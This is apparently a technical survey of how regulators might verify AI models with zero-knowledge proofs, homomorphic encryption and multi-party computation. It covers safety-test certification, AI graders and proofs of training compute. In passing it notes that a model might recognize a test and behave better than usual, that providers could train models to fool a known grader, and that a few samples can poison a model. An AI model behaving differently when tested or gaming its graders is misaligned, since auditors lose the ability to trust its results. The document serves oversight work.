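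*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check fairness without individual test cases. It uses a formula that calculates an upper limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates. The formula needs only the network's weights and summary statistics about the population, such as the difference in average income between the groups. The provider proves that it evaluated the formula correctly. There is no test set to leak, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether a chatbot will help with fraud.

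| System | What the provider proves | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT (2022) | Fairness on its own training data | Decision trees and random forests | 0.0005 seconds per decision, averaged over many |
| Evaluation attestations (2024) | Outputs or score on a test set | Language model, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token |
| ZkAudit (2024) | Any agreed computation on data and weights | MobileNet v2 and a small recommender | $0.42 to $8,456 per audit |
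| FairProof (2024) | Fairness of one decision | Network of about 130 parameters | About 1 to 4 minutes per decision |
| OATH (2024) | Fairness of decisions already made | Logistic regression | About 5,000 seconds per audit, on a laptop |
| FairZK (2025) | A limit on unfairness, computed from the weights | Network of 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |

Proving has since become much faster. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second for a model that uses 68,000 times as many parameters per token as the language model South and colleagues tested. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) adapts certification to large language models and lets the auditor include a safety check in its challenges, but its prototype measures only the main operations of such a model. None of these systems has certified a frontier model.

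Slow proofs also suit certification, because a provider needs to certify each version of a model once, not once per customer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand, while a busy service may do better with methods that need less computation, such as sampling.

### Commit first, then draw the questions

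Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found that six were at least partly vulnerable to attacks in which a model passes its audit but does badly on new data.

A certified score covers only one particular set of questions, while the auditor wants to know how the model will handle questions that customers have yet to ask. Luck and colleagues therefore wrote a security definition for certification as a whole. It keeps the usual requirements that the provider cannot change the committed model and that the auditor learns nothing else about it. It then adds two requirements about the entire distribution of possible questions:

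- **Completeness:** if the model meets the standard across the distribution, an honest provider passes, except with a small probability.
- **Relaxed soundness:** if the model misses a slightly looser standard across the distribution, the provider fails, except with a small probability, however it cheats.

The looser standard is necessary because the auditor can ask only a limited number of questions. No practical test can reliably distinguish a model that fails 5 percent of the time from one that fails 5.001 percent. Under the definition, the auditor must state how large a difference the test may miss.

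The remedy is mainly to carry out the steps in the right order. The provider commits to its model, the auditor then draws the test questions at random, and the provider proves the model's result. The provider fixed the model and its training data before the auditor drew the questions, so the questions are independent of both. Luck and colleagues prove that this protocol meets their definition, and several of the older proof systems would fit into it.

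Suppose a safety standard allows a true failure rate of at most *t*, and the auditor allows a margin of δ, passing any model whose measured rate is at most *t* + δ. With *n* questions, the probability of failing a model that meets the standard is at most 2 exp(−2*n*δ²), and so is the probability of passing a model whose true rate is above *t* + 2δ. For example, with a standard of 5 percent, a δ of 1 percentage point and 40,000 questions, a model that meets the standard has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing the test, and a model whose true failure rate is above 7 percent has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. Models in between may pass or fail. Raising δ to 2 points reduces the number of questions needed for the same error bound to 10,000, but raises the upper limit to 9 percent.

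This protocol works only if the auditor keeps the questions secret until the provider has committed. Even then, the provider sees them when it runs the model, so the auditor cannot safely reuse them for the next version. Luck and colleagues suggest three solutions: collecting fresh questions for every audit, using further cryptography to hide the questions during the test, or auditing the answers that real customers receive, as OATH does. Fresh questions may be hard to find for subjects such as biological weapons, where only a few experts can write them.

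Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If a bad model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, a provider that submits 100 bad models has nearly a 10 percent chance of getting at least one through. A regulator would have to limit attempts or make the test stricter after each failure.

The provider also needs protection, since a hostile auditor could pick questions it already knows the model gets wrong. In 2022, Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed a design whose order of events Luck and colleagues consider sound. The client commits to a test set and the provider commits to a model before the client reveals the questions. Both pay a deposit, and the provider loses its deposit if it cannot prove the required accuracy. The two commitments stop each side from adjusting to the other's choice. A regulator would still need a public rule for drawing the questions, because the commitments do not show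 that the questions are representative.

### How many questions are enough?

The bound in the previous calculation comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true failure rate is. In a test of *n* random cases, the probability that the measured rate differs from the true rate by δ or more is at most 2 exp(−2*n*δ²). To estimate the rate to within two percentage points at 99 percent confidence, the auditor sets δ to 0.02 and the bound to 0.01, which gives about 6,600 cases. If each case fills FlashProve's 1,024-token window, proving them all at 110 tokens per second takes about 17 hours on one H100 chip.

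The provider could save most of that time by committing to all 6,600 answers and proving a random sample. To lower the measured failure rate by one percentage point, a dishonest provider would have to fake at least 66 answers, and a sample of about 460 would include at least one of them 99 percent of the time.

A regulator might tolerate a failure rate of 5 percent for clumsy attempts at fraud, but would want a far lower limit for something like help with a biological weapon. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, this chance falls to 5 percent at about 3 million cases. An auditor who sees no failures in 3 million cases can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below one in a million. If the model failed even once, the auditor would need to test more cases to support the same claim.

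At the same length and speed, proving 3 million cases takes about 7,800 H100-hours. A hundred chips could finish in a little over three days, for about $23,000 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. *Sable* (2026), which describes another proof system, gives FlashProve's proving time as 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token. At that rate, a model with ten times as many active parameters would take about ten times as long. Even ten times the bill would be a modest expense for a company that trains frontier models.

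The auditor would also receive about 56 terabytes of proofs, at 18.78 megabytes each, and need about 17,500 thread-hours to check them, at 21 seconds per proof on one processor thread. Proving only a small sample of the answers does not help here, because the provider would need to hide just one or two failures among 3 million answers, and the sample would almost certainly miss them.

The harder problem is finding 3 million suitable cases. They must be new to the provider, and the auditor must draw them independently from a distribution that resembles real use. Lightly reworded copies of a thousand questions would not count, because a model that handles one version of a question safely will probably handle the other versions safely too. The cases must also fit into 1,024 tokens, which rules out long conversations, where safety training may be less effective.

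A very low average failure rate may also be less reassuring than it sounds. At a rate of one in a million, a service that answers a billion requests a day could still produce up to a thousand failures a day. People who want harmful help also keep trying prompts until one works and then share it, so their prompts are not a random sample. An auditor can include known attack methods in the distribution of test prompts, but the statistics do not cover methods invented after the test or a model that recognizes the test and behaves better than usual.

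### Who grades the answers?

For a multiple-choice test, the provider's proof can check each answer against a key. It can also apply other fixed scoring rules. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a tool that computes standard text scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE, inside a zero-knowledge proof without revealing the model's outputs. These scores measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. They are a poor measure of safety because a refusal can share most of its vocabulary with instructions for making a bomb.

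Computer code is more difficult because a grader usually has to run it. South and colleagues note that a provider that wanted to keep the code secret would have to prove both that the model wrote the code and that the provider ran it correctly.

The simplest solution for open-ended answers is to let the auditor read them. Proofs of inference show that the answers are genuine without revealing the weights, and the auditor grades the answers as in any other test. This should be enough for a national regulator that trusts its own staff. It is less suitable if the provider does not want to hand over the answers, which could include working cyberattacks, or if a foreign government also has to accept the result. It is also impractical for 3 million answers.

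A second AI model could do the grading. The auditor publishes a commitment to the grading model and its instructions before the test, then gives both to the provider once the provider has committed to the model under test. The provider then proves that the committed model produced each answer, that each verdict came from running the grader on that same answer, and that the number of failures is within the limit. The answers can stay secret. The grader must process every question and answer, so if it is as large as the model under test, the proving time at least doubles. *VRMaaS* (2026) proposes a related verifiable service for reward models, which score another model's answers during training.

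The grader needs the same protection as the questions. A provider that knows the grader in advance can train a model to write answers the grader scores highly, whether or not they are safe. The provider learns the grader's identity from an audit, so the auditor should use a different grader next time. The auditor should also hide from the grader which model wrote each answer. In a pilot study, *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found that AI judges changed some of their scores when told which model had written an answer. The paper proposes that graders commit to their scores before anyone reveals the models' names.

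A proof can establish that the agreed grader gave a certain verdict, but the verdict may be wrong. A grader that raises one false alarm per 10,000 answers would flag about 300 safe answers in a test of 3 million, and people would have to review them before anyone could say that the model had no failures. Missed failures are worse, because nobody would review them. If the grader catches only half of real failures, 3 million cases without a confirmed failure show a failure rate below two in a million rather than one in a million. To estimate how many failures the grader misses, the auditor needs a collection of real failures that people have identified, and there may be very few of the rarest and most serious kinds.

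## Can a proof show how a model was trained?

Some rules concern how a company made its model, and a test of the finished model cannot show whether the company followed them. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations over the whole of training to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A US executive order used 10²⁶ until a later order revoked it in January 2025. As Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), both thresholds rely on companies to report their own figures. The finished weights do not show how much computation a company used, because a file of the same size can come from a short training run or a long one. Other rules might ban certain training data, or require or forbid a particular stage of training.

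A large training run repeats the same kind of step 100,000 times or more. In each step, the company runs the model on a batch of examples (the forward pass), works out how changing each weight would reduce the error (the backward pass), and updates the weights. A proof of training has to cover all three parts, and each step starts from the weights the last one produced.

Researchers have built proofs of three claims: that the company computed every training step correctly, that the training had a certain property, such as protecting privacy, and that the finished model reaches a stated result. Only the first kind of proof covers the whole computation, and it takes by far the most computing power to produce for a given model.

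### Proving every step

An early system, from 2023, handled logistic regression, a simple formula that estimates a probability from weighted inputs. Garg, Goel and colleagues report in *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?* that training on 250,000 records took two or three seconds and proving it took about an hour. Policharla (2024), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, puts the overhead at about 4,000 times. That is higher than these timings imply, perhaps because the hour leaves out preparation done before the data arrive. The team accepted larger proofs and slower checking to make proving faster, because a regulator checks each model's training only once.

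Policharla gives the example of health insurance. The Affordable Care Act lets insurers set premiums by location, age, tobacco use, type of plan and whether the plan covers dependents. An insurer could prove that it trained its model on those five facts and nothing else. The proof would not show that the model treats everyone fairly, because age and location can help predict a person's race or gender. It also could not show that the records were accurate.

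Kaizen, from 2024, proves the training of an image-recognition network with 10.1 million parameters. It takes 882 seconds to prove each training step, according to *zkLLMPoT*, so proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Other designs are much faster. For example, zkDL takes less than a second per step for a network of about the same size, according to a figure cited by Liu and Sharma in *Training Witnesses* (2026). But if proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, even zkDL could need up to 11 hours for one step of a 405-billion-parameter model.

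VeriLoRA can handle larger models because it proves only fine-tuning. It uses LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), who first called the system *zkLoRA*, proved one training step on a single example in 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter one. Checking the proof took less than four seconds, but making the commitments added between 156 and 554 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives the developers' own figure for the overhead as about 1,000 times. Its researchers, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, measured overheads of 5,000 times with short inputs and 11,100 times with long ones on a 7-billion-parameter model.

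VeriLoRA takes the original model as given, so the company could have trained that model on any data and with any amount of computing. Like a proof of inference, a VeriLoRA proof applies to a version of the model converted from floating-point numbers to integers. To prove exactly the training that took place, a company would have to train in integers from the start, and nobody yet knows how well that would work for large models.

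### Proving a property or a result

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. The usual method caps the influence of each training example and adds random noise at every training step. Noise tends to make the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to add less than it promised. Confidential-DPproof can show that the company kept its promise, but it takes about 100 hours for a classifier with 41,000 parameters, and the auditor has to stay online throughout. VeriDP handles networks of up to 11.2 million parameters and takes between 0.34 and 8.5 seconds per training example. Neither proof establishes whether the company was allowed to use the data.

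ZkAudit is better suited to enforcing a ban on particular training data, because it also proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed dataset. The auditor can then check whether a particular item is in that dataset. *zkLLMPoT* reports that ZkAudit takes 328 seconds per step for a 3.5-million-parameter network. An exact search would still miss a banned text that someone had lightly reworded.

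Despite the "proof of training" in its name, *zkLLMPoT* tests only the finished model, like other certification systems. It checks how well the model predicts text that the auditor picks, and leaves out the backward pass and the updates. The proof takes the same amount of computation however long the training lasted. For 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These figures are sums of separate timings of the prototype's operations on synthetic data.

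A customer could use such a proof to confirm that a medical model had learned something from its fine-tuning. In one published case, the prediction error on biomedical text fell from 1.32 to 0.99, while the error on the original kind of text rose from 1.19 to 1.63. An unusually low error on a single document can also suggest that the model trained on it, though an ordinary error doesn't rule this out. The proof can't show whether training crossed a compute threshold, because two companies can reach the same result with very different amounts of computing.

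| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time | Overhead | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Every step | Logistic regression | About 1 hour per run | About 4,000 | Accuracy of the records |
| Kaizen | Every step | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step | Not given | Origin of the data |
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds per step | About 1,000 to 11,100 | Training of the original model |
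| Confidential-DPproof | Differential privacy | 41,000 parameters | About 100 hours per run | Not given | Right to use the data |
| VeriDP | Differential privacy | Up to 11.2 million parameters | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example | 92 to 143, on tiny models | Right to use the data |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Result of the finished model | 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41 to 131 seconds per 512 tokens | Not given | Data, steps and computing used |

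### A design for frontier training

No existing system can verify a frontier model's entire training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues, from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by roughly 500,000. They project that their own design would add only 2 to 10 percent. Most of the difference comes from proving only a small random sample of the work. The design also relies on a physical device to record what the servers did.

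1. Before training, the company publishes a hash that fixes its data, its initial weights and a full specification of the model and training method. The specification stays secret. The auditor picks random examples from the data, and the company proves that it can run one step on them as specified.
2. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The company publishes these hashes in a chain, so it cannot change an earlier one later.
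3. A device on the cables between servers makes its own hashes of the traffic.
4. When the run ends, the auditor signs the chain and reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed decides which steps, layers and values to check.
5. The company reruns the selected steps from saved weights. It then proves that the results are correct and match both its published hashes and the traffic record.

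Without the traffic record, all the evidence would come from the company, which could invent a consistent history for a run that never took place. Ideally, the auditor would own the recording device. A network card with signed software would be easier to install but would give weaker protection against a skilled attacker. Neither device can record traffic between chips inside a server.

The design also avoids converting the model to integers. It splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, and proves that the chip multiplied, added and rounded them correctly. This makes the proof take more computation, because rounding breaks the exact algebra that sumcheck relies on. The proof instead recomputes 4,605 random entries of each large matrix product. If 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about one in 10²⁰.

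Even with this shortcut, the team estimates that proving one full training step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. For a $100 million training run, they suggest 10,000 checks of single operations (about $12 each), 600 checks of one or a few layers, and only ten checks of full steps. Together, these checks would cost about $326,000, or a third of 1 percent of the training budget.

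The company must also keep the weights it may need for a check. One copy takes up 810 gigabytes, so copies from the last 100 steps take up 81 terabytes. If the auditor could choose any step of the run, the company would have to keep every copy or be able to recreate it exactly from occasional backups. If the company cannot produce the data for a selected step, the auditor has to count that as a failure, because choosing another step would let a dishonest company discard incriminating data and still pass.

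### Checking a compute threshold

The specification determines how many operations each step takes. Each proof adds that number to a running total and confirms that the total is still below the limit the company declared.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, nearly four times the EU threshold. Suppose a company did a similar run but declared only 10²⁵ operations. If it had trained a larger model than it declared, either the weights would not fit the shape in its specification or the extra layers would make the backward pass inconsistent. If it had run extra steps, the network device would have counted them. If it had trained on 3.8 times as much data as it declared, only one step in 3.8 would use declared data, and the chance that four random checks all landed on such steps would be (1/3.8)⁴, or about half of 1 percent.

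Large violations like these are easy to find, so the team expects a check of the compute threshold alone to cost only $15,000 to $25,000. This makes it a more promising first use than checking a ban on data, where a violation can be very small.

However, the count begins with the initial weights, and the basic design does not prove that these were random. A company could train a model elsewhere, declare the result as its starting point, and prove only a short final run. The paper outlines an extension to close this gap, but it is not ready for use and would have to show that the initial weights came from a public procedure. If a company never declares a run, there is no chain to check, so regulators would need other evidence to find the run.

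### How many steps should an auditor check?

Suppose 1 percent of the steps in a training run are false, and an auditor checks steps at random. Each check has a 99 percent chance of landing on a correct step, so the chance that 300 checks find no false steps is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. The auditor therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. With 1,000 checks, the chance of finding none falls to about 1 in 23,000. These figures don't depend on the length of the run.

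They assume that checking a false step always exposes it. Checking the full step should do this if enough of the step is wrong, but 300 full checks would cost about $4.3 million. The ten in the team's suggested plan would have less than a 10 percent chance of finding a false step. The 10,000 cheap checks would land on about 100 false steps, but each covers a single operation and could miss an error elsewhere in the step. The suggested plan is therefore good at catching a company that invented whole steps, but much less reliable at catching one that altered a few layers.

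Sampling is weakest when a few false steps are enough to do harm. If only ten of 100,000 steps are false, 300 checks have a 3 percent chance of finding one. To reach 95 percent, the auditor would have to check about a quarter of the run. With full-step proofs, that would cost more than $350 million, several times the price of the training. Checking only which data each step used would be much cheaper but would require the same number of checks. Liu and Sharma cite research suggesting that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of samples to poison a language model. As training runs grow, those samples make up a smaller share of the data and become harder to find by sampling.

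### The cost of repeating a step exactly

The company has to reproduce a selected step down to the last bit, because any difference changes the hash. The chips therefore have to add floating-point numbers in a fixed order, which slows them down.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this slowdown while training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips. It was 1.6 percent with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent with 4,096 and 8.2 percent with 8,192. These measurements account for most of their estimate of 2 to 10 percent, but the estimate is for a model 58 times larger, which would train on thousands of chips.

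Larger runs often split each layer across several chips, which must constantly combine their results. Existing software has settings that make this step exact, but they reduce communication speed between the chips by 64 to 89 percent. The team thinks custom software could avoid most of this loss, but has not built it. Longer sequences would probably increase the slowdown too, since it comes mainly from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others.

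Exact checking can also wrongly flag honest companies. Chips sometimes make an error without reporting it, perhaps once in every 10,000 to 100,000 hours. At that rate, a run of 10 million chip-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors. A thousand errors could affect 1 percent of the steps in a 100,000-step run, the same share as in the example of cheating. A rerun of an affected step would not match the published hashes, and the auditor has no established way to tell a faulty chip from a dishonest company.

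### What the design does not yet cover

The design applies to dense models, which use all their weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router chooses which weights to use as the model runs, so the specification cannot list the calculations in advance. The company would have to publish a hash of the router's choices at every step and prove that each choice was correct. FlashProve already proves such choices for inference. In training, the choices also determine what the servers send one another, which makes it harder to match the traffic record to the calculation.

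It also covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model writes answers and learns from the scores they receive, so the training data do not exist when the company makes its first commitment. A proof would have to show that the model, as it was at that point in training, wrote each answer using random numbers fixed in advance, and that the score was correct. If another AI model gives the scores, the company would have to commit to that model's training as well. The researchers suggest starting with mathematics and programming problems, where a fixed rule can score the answers.

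These gaps matter for a compute threshold because reinforcement learning can add a lot of computing after pretraining ends. They also leave the proof unconnected to the model the public uses, because the last hash in the chain identifies the pretrained weights, which the company will usually train further before release.

The team expects a working proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is the backward pass. Nobody has yet proved one in native floating-point arithmetic for a full language model, and the team's first target is a model with only a million parameters. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, the team would have to redesign the protocol. The projected cost and date are reasons to fund the research, but a regulator should not yet write a rule that depends on them.

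Liu and Sharma have measured the overhead of a simpler system called Witnesses, which records a fingerprint of the weights after every update and replays a random 1 percent of the updates. For a model with 2 billion parameters on two chips, this increased training time by at most 19 percent. That is more than the overhead projected for the far more ambitious design, though better engineering might reduce it. In tests, Witnesses reliably detected undeclared data once there was enough to poison the model.

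The fast version of Witnesses does not use zero-knowledge proofs. The verifier needs the initial weights, and the evidence comes from a scrambled program on the trainer's own machine. The evidence is reliable only if the trainer cannot copy or alter that program. This may be acceptable for a public leaderboard of research models, the system's intended use, but a frontier company trying to stay below a legal threshold would have much more money and a stronger motive to break the program.

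## What can homomorphic encryption add?

When a company proves its model's score on a safety test, it sees the auditor's questions, so the auditor cannot safely reuse them. Homomorphic encryption would let the company run its model on questions it cannot read. It could also let a regulator run a model whose weights the regulator cannot read.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

A toy scheme, simplified from one that Gentry uses to explain the idea, can encrypt a single digit *m*. The secret key is 10,007. To encrypt *m*, the owner of the key picks two random whole numbers, *q* and *e*, and computes

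*c* = 10,007 × *q* + 10 × *e* + *m*

To decrypt *c*, she divides it by 10,007 and reads the last digit of the remainder.

1. She encrypts 2 with *q* = 41 and *e* = 3, which gives 410,319. She encrypts 3 with *q* = 67 and *e* = 5, which gives 670,522. She sends both results to a server.
2. The server, which does not have the key, adds them and returns 1,080,841. She divides by 10,007, gets a remainder of 85, and reads 5, which is 2 + 3.
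3. The server multiplies them and returns 275,127,916,518. The remainder is 1,696, so she reads 6, which is 2 × 3.

The server can also multiply a ciphertext (an encrypted value) by an ordinary number. Four times 410,319 leaves a remainder of 128, so she reads 8. A company that runs its own weights on encrypted questions would mostly use this operation.

A real key has to be much longer, because anyone could find this one by trial and error. Real schemes also replace the single numbers with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients. But they hide the message in a similar way, by adding a small random error called noise, which is the term 10 × *e* in the toy scheme.

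Noise grows with every operation. If the server multiplies the product by the first ciphertext again, the remainder should be 1,696 × 32 = 54,272. That is larger than the key, so the division leaves 4,237 instead. The owner then reads 7 rather than the correct digit, 2, which is the last digit of 2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, gives the server an encrypted copy of the decryption key. When a ciphertext becomes too noisy, the server uses that copy to run the decryption procedure under encryption, which produces a new ciphertext of the same message with a fixed amount of noise, regardless of how many operations came before. In the jeweler analogy, the locked box's gloves stiffen with use, so the workers push the box into a new one that already contains the old box's key, open the old box inside it, and continue with fresh gloves.

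Bootstrapping is slow. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) counted 5,890 bootstraps when they ran a 128-token prompt through Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They measured 14.5 milliseconds for one bootstrap on an Nvidia B200 chip, so the bootstraps would take about 85 seconds of the 241-second run.

### Approximate and bitwise schemes

Most encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, named after its inventors. One CKKS ciphertext can hold 32,768 numbers, and a single operation acts on all of them. The results are slightly inexact, but this usually has little effect on a neural network's output. CKKS can only add numbers, multiply them and shift their positions, so programmers have to replace functions such as softmax with polynomials that approximate them over a chosen range of inputs.

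The main alternative, TFHE, encrypts single bits or small whole numbers. Its results are exact, apart from a small, known chance of failure. Its bootstrapping step can also look up a value in a table, so it can handle comparisons and other functions that CKKS can only approximate, but it processes far fewer numbers at a time. Zama's *Bootstrapping TFHE Ciphertexts in Less than One Millisecond* reports that speed for 4-bit values on a graphics chip. TFHE used to be much faster than CKKS for a single value, but in *TUTTI*, Köstler and Guimarães (2026) bootstrapped one CKKS number in 4.6 milliseconds, compared with 7.3 milliseconds for TFHE on the same processor. *ROSETTA* (2026) combines the two schemes to generate text.

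The approximations in CKKS could distort the results of a safety audit. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose the ranges for their approximations by running the model on ordinary text. They added safety margins because they could not guarantee that every input would stay within range. Safety tests often include deliberately strange prompts, which seem more likely to fall outside it. The encrypted model might then produce nonsense where the ordinary model would have given a dangerous answer. Jayashankar and colleagues leave the effect of adversarial inputs to future work.

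### Two ways to run an encrypted audit

| | Regulator encrypts its questions | Company encrypts its model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key | Regulator | Company, or both jointly |
| Who runs the model | Company | Regulator |
| What the company learns | Number and length of the questions | Only what it decrypts |
| What the regulator learns | The answers | The model's architecture and the decrypted answers |
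| What remains unproved | Which model the company ran | Which model the company encrypted |

The systems that Fan, Jayashankar and their colleagues built follow the first arrangement, but they are designed for customers who want privacy from a cloud service. Some of their shortcuts would not suit an audit. In Fan and colleagues' system, for example, the customer looks up each token in a table that is part of the model. This does no harm there because they treat the weights as public, but a company with a secret model would have to give the regulator that table or do the lookup under encryption.

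The answers can also reveal something about the weights, and with enough of them a regulator could train a copy of the model. The company can limit this by capping the number of questions and adding extra noise to the ciphertexts it returns, which hides traces of the calculation. It could reveal even less by returning only the total score, but then it would have to run the grader under encryption too. With CKKS, the small errors in decrypted numbers can help someone work out the key, so the regulator should share only a verdict or rounded results.

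In the second arrangement, the regulator ends up with encrypted answers that only the company can decrypt. To keep the answers private, the regulator can add a random number to each one, ask the company to decrypt the sum, and then subtract the random number. The company then cannot tell what it is decrypting, so a dishonest regulator could send it model weights disguised in the same way and recover the model one weight at a time. To prevent this, the regulator would have to prove that each ciphertext came from running the model on a question. Splitting the key between the two sides would not remove the problem, because the company would still have to decide whether to help decrypt something it cannot read.

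The second arrangement would also take more computation, because both the weights and the intermediate values would be encrypted. Memory is another obstacle. Jayashankar and colleagues reduced the memory needed to store the weights of Llama 3 8B in the form that CKKS requires from 112 terabytes to under one terabyte, by exploiting repeated patterns in the unencrypted weights. That method would not carry over directly to encrypted weights.

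### How long encrypted inference takes

Three recent systems have run Llama 3 8B on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or about 100 words. They are Cerium (Jayashankar and colleagues), Themis (Fan and colleagues) and TurboFHE (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026). TurboFHE, published in November, is the fastest of the three.

| System | One H100 | Eight H100s | Fastest reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
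| Cerium | 370 seconds | 62 seconds | 43 seconds on eight B200s |
| Themis | 366 seconds | not given | 366 seconds on one H100 |
| TurboFHE | 94.5 seconds | 25.3 seconds | 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000s |

TurboFHE's advantage on one chip comes mostly from a better arrangement of the encrypted arithmetic. When You and colleagues ran Cerium's version of the model on TurboFHE, both programs took about 10.6 seconds per block of the network on one H100.

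Without encryption, the same chip processes the prompt in about 0.03 seconds, so encryption makes it roughly 3,000 times slower with TurboFHE and 12,000 times slower with Cerium.

These times cover only reading the prompt, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. At TurboFHE's speed, 6,600 multiple-choice questions would take about 173 H100-hours, or about $520 at $3 per hour. Written answers cost far more. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took just under 100 seconds to generate each token. At that rate, 6,600 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 37,000 chip-hours and cost about $110,000.

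A regulator could afford either audit, but Llama 3 8B is far smaller than a frontier model. Mixture-of-experts models are also harder to audit this way because the router's choice depends on the encrypted question, so the company cannot see which expert to run. The simplest solution is to run them all, which for Llama 4 Maverick would mean using all 400 billion parameters instead of 17 billion.

Dedicated chips may help less than their designers hoped. Jayashankar and colleagues compared Cerium, running on eight B200s, with published chip designs. Cerium matched one design, CraterLake, and came within a factor of 4.4 of the fastest, Cinnamon. The figures for the chips came from simulations, not manufactured hardware. The designs also lack the memory to run a model as large as Llama 3 8B.

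### Encryption does not show which model ran

Even if a regulator encrypts its questions, a company could answer them with a safer model than the one it sells, and the decrypted answers would still look sensible. Jayashankar and colleagues state that encryption alone does not guarantee a correct computation. Fan, Yu and their colleagues all assume that the server follows the rules, which a regulator cannot assume about the company it is auditing.

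*Verifiable homomorphic encryption* adds evidence that the server did the right calculation. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) shows how to build it from an ordinary encryption scheme, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. In an audit, the public values would be the commitment *c*, the encrypted question *X* and the encrypted answer *Y*. The company would prove that it has a model *M* and random digits *r* for which *c* = Commit(*M*; *r*) and *Y* is the result of running *M* on *X* under encryption. Anyone could check the proof without being able to read the question, the answer or the weights.

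The proof is difficult because it has to cover the encrypted arithmetic, including every bootstrap. In November 2025, *Proving Correct Execution of TFHE’s Bootstrapping using plonky2* (Tremblay Thibault, 2025) presented the first practical proof of a complete bootstrap, which took just under 20 minutes. A year later, *Northstar* (Yeoh, Eloul and colleagues, 2026) reported a proving time of 7.3 seconds, about 100 times as long as the 71 milliseconds the bootstrap itself takes. The proof is 0.84 megabytes and takes 32 milliseconds to check. A rival system, HasteBoots, needs only 3.25 seconds but produces a proof of 162.5 megabytes. *Verifiable Bootstrapping from Lattice-based Folding* (Deo and Tremblay Thibault, 2026) made the proofs smaller, but proving and checking became much slower.

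Nobody has published such a proof for a language model. If a 100-fold overhead also applied to TurboFHE, proving one 128-token prompt would take about 2.7 hours on an H100. This is a crude estimate, since the proofs were for TFHE and TurboFHE uses CKKS. The total computing time would be around 300,000 times that of running the model normally, compared with about 72 times for FlashProve, which does not hide the prompt from the company.

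Proofs for simpler calculations are closer to practical use. *Succinctly Verifiable Computation over Additively-Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2026) covers calculations that never multiply two encrypted values, and lets the server commit to its own inputs without revealing them. This would suit a lender whose model adds up weighted facts about an applicant. *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* (2026) gives proofs of 183 to 250 kilobytes for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation, but a proof for the whole model would also have to cover attention and softmax. Other researchers have tried lighter checks instead of full proofs, some of which mix in inputs whose correct results the client already knows. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes attacks on schemes that use these lighter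 checks.

A regulator might do better to combine encryption with ordinary proofs of inference. The company would commit to its model and answer 5,000 encrypted questions. The regulator would then reveal 100 of them, chosen at random, and the company would prove how the committed model answers them. If the company had used another model that answered one question in ten differently, the chance that all 100 answers matched would be about 1 in 38,000. The other 4,900 questions would stay secret. The regulator would have to allow for some mismatches even from an honest company, because the encrypted version of the model is only approximate.

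In the second arrangement, the regulator runs the model itself, so the company only has to prove that the encrypted weights match its commitment. It would have to do this once per model, not once per question.

### Other ways to keep both sides' secrets

Secure multi-party computation can also protect both the weights and the questions, but the company's and the regulator's servers have to exchange messages throughout the calculation. Yu and colleagues object that such systems need heavy communication or a third party that will not collude, and give the customer's computer too much work. These objections are weaker in an audit, because a regulator could install its own servers next to the company's.

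The available timings do not show which method is faster. *FESC* (2026) cites PUMA, a multi-party system whose paper reports running a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in five minutes. For BERT-Base, a much smaller model, Jayashankar and colleagues give 91 seconds for BOLT, which combines multi-party computation with homomorphic encryption, and 8.8 seconds for Cerium, which used eight B200 GPUs. Multi-party protocols can include checks that expose a party who breaks the rules, but the company could still enter the wrong weights unless it proved that the weights it entered matched its commitment.

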